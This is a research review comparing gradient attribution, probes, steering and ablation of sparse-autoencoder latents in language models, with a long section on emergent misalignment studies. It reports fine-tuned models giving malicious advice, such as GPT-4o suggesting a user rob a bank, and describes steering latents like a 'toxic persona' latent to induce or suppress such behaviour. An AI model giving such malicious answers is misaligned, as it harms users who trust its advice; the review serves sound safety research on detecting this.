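| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$, always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The attribution is closer to the actual effect in the first two rows, but in the third row the probe matches the actual effect exactly and the attribution is twice the actual effect. A gradient describes the response to a very small edit. Setting an activation of 2 to zero is a large edit, and the response weakens as the activation falls.

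### Gradients and probes on four models

The experiments used one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks had short answers, such as capital cities, antonyms and sums.

When the group steered latents by small amounts, the attribution was closer to the real effect than the probe's slope was in all 380 cases. The slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The typical edit changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. The attribution was almost guaranteed to do well here, because steering by a tiny amount is another way to measure a gradient.

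As a harder test, the group next made larger edits, steering each latent by its maximum observed activation. The attribution still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases for every model, while the probe had the right sign in 50% to 83%. When the group steered by five times the maximum, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size in 39% to 74% of cases.

When the group ablated single latents, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Probes did so in only 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because they read only the last token. They predicted no change for latents that were inactive there, and the group counted "no change" as a wrong answer.

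Probes that average a latent over all tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 34% to 54% of cases for GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and in 16% for Llama. Some of this disagreement is noise from the small samples. In the steering comparison, the last-token probe's slope and the attribution were both clearly different from zero in 141 cases. They had opposite signs in 27 of these, or 19%, which is probably a better estimate of how often probes really get the sign wrong.

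The group also used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated the sets on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and a larger effect than those chosen by contrastive selection in 24. The difference from contrastive selection was no longer significant after correcting for the five comparisons. The test somewhat favored attribution because that method looked for latents whose effects add up, while the others ranked latents one at a time and could choose latents whose effects cancel out.

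These results cover one layer per model and tasks where the output is a single number. Behaviours such as flattery or malice appear over whole paragraphs, and a researcher would have to find a number that measures them before calculating a gradient.

### Screening latents for emergent misalignment

A common alternative is to shortlist latents by their activations and then test each one by steering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this method to study emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

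The group trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and recorded activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then narrowed the latents down in stages.

| Step | Latents kept | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by increase in activation | 1,000 | These latents are more active after fine-tuning | Whether the increase affects the answers |
| Steer the original model at one strength | 40 | Adding the direction can produce malicious answers | Whether fine-tuning works this way |
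| Steer at 15 strengths and keep answers coherent | 10 | The effect does not require garbled text | Whether it holds on other prompts |
| Subtract the direction in misaligned models | 10 | The misaligned answers depend partly on it | Whether other latents contribute as much |

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth in the first ranking. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play one, so the group called it the "toxic persona" latent. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A researcher who looked only at the five largest increases would have missed all ten.

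Steering every latent on the shortlist, whatever its label, was also useful, because two of the final ten had labels about miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative, which few people would have picked as causes of malice.

Steering alone would be weak evidence about fine-tuning, since adding a direction for toxic speech could make almost any model toxic. The evidence here is stronger because the toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned model, and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour. The group also found that adding it to the original model improved the model's predictions of the bad advice in the training data. Since training favours changes that improve prediction, fine-tuning on this data would tend to strengthen the latent.

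The shortlist can still exclude latents that matter. When the group ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. Latents that influence the answers without becoming more active would never be shortlisted, like the *Candida* genes that are necessary but whose expression doesn't change.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage search on four open models with a better comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field. A latent that becomes more active only because the texts are about medicine should do so in both copies and cancel out. From the 200 latents whose activity increased most in each field and the 200 whose activity decreased most, they picked about 30 per model, mainly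 by their descriptions.

About 20% of the candidates produced misalignment, but a latent's rank by size of change in the first stage did not predict its effect in the second. As a control, the group steered 50 random latents from the top 200 in each of three models. At their best strengths, these produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. The descriptions therefore helped identify latents that produce misalignment. The group tried extra strengths for promising latents, which gave those latents more chances to score well, but this probably can't explain such a large gap. Steering random latents from the whole dictionary would have shown how much the shortlist contributed.

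Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. A latent that could produce misalignment could not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that had caused the most misalignment did not restore good behaviour across the three fields, although subtracting another latent in Gemma 2 did.

Intervening *during* fine-tuning tests more directly whether training relies on a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction throughout one kind of fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. In another experiment on a smaller model, however, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, although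 removing the direction from the same model lowered it. Training may have compensated for the constant steering, but each condition was run only once, so the increase needs to be replicated.

### When interventions mislead

Steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Wang and colleagues, for example, first added to every token an edit 0.4 times as large as a typical activation vector. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, therefore interprets only the direction and consistency of steering effects, not their size. Ma and colleagues avoided most of this problem by inserting words into the text, but inserting words can't isolate a single latent.

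Ablation is usually a smaller edit, but it can miss latents that matter, because removing one may change nothing if others carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* adds that a model can also recover the missing information from other tokens. Yeast geneticists face the same problem when one gene can replace another, and they have built 23 million strains with two altered genes each to look for such pairs. Testing every pair among 2.1 million latents would take about 2.2 trillion interventions, so covering all the combinations is impractical even if each experiment takes little compute.

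Researchers can instead ablate a group of latents together. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself after steering has pushed it off topic. Ablating 26 latents associated with this behaviour reduced it from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, while ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce it. The effect also held on new prompts in five other subject areas. These latents contribute to self-correction, but it still occurred nearly three quarters as often without them.

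The result of an ablation also depends on what researchers measure. They often measure how much the model's next-token prediction changes. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that the highest-scoring latent by this measure promotes the letter "k", and that it scored 12 times as high as the runner-up. Replacing the latent's activation with a value from another text, instead of zero, does not remove this dependence, because both edits push the model along the same direction.

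Finally, interventions are easy to run, so researchers can try many of them, and some useless ones will score well by chance. To find latents that cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues tested 1,600 combinations of latent and strength, all on the same 44 prompts they had used to make the shortlist. Suppose that a useless edit makes 2% of answers look malicious to the grader, and that each latent's score comes from 44 answers. Among 1,000 useless latents, about 11 would still score 9% or more, enough to fill a final list of ten. The toxic persona latent is unlikely to be a chance result, because suppressing it also reduced misalignment in several fine-tuned models. Latents without that support would need testing on new prompts.
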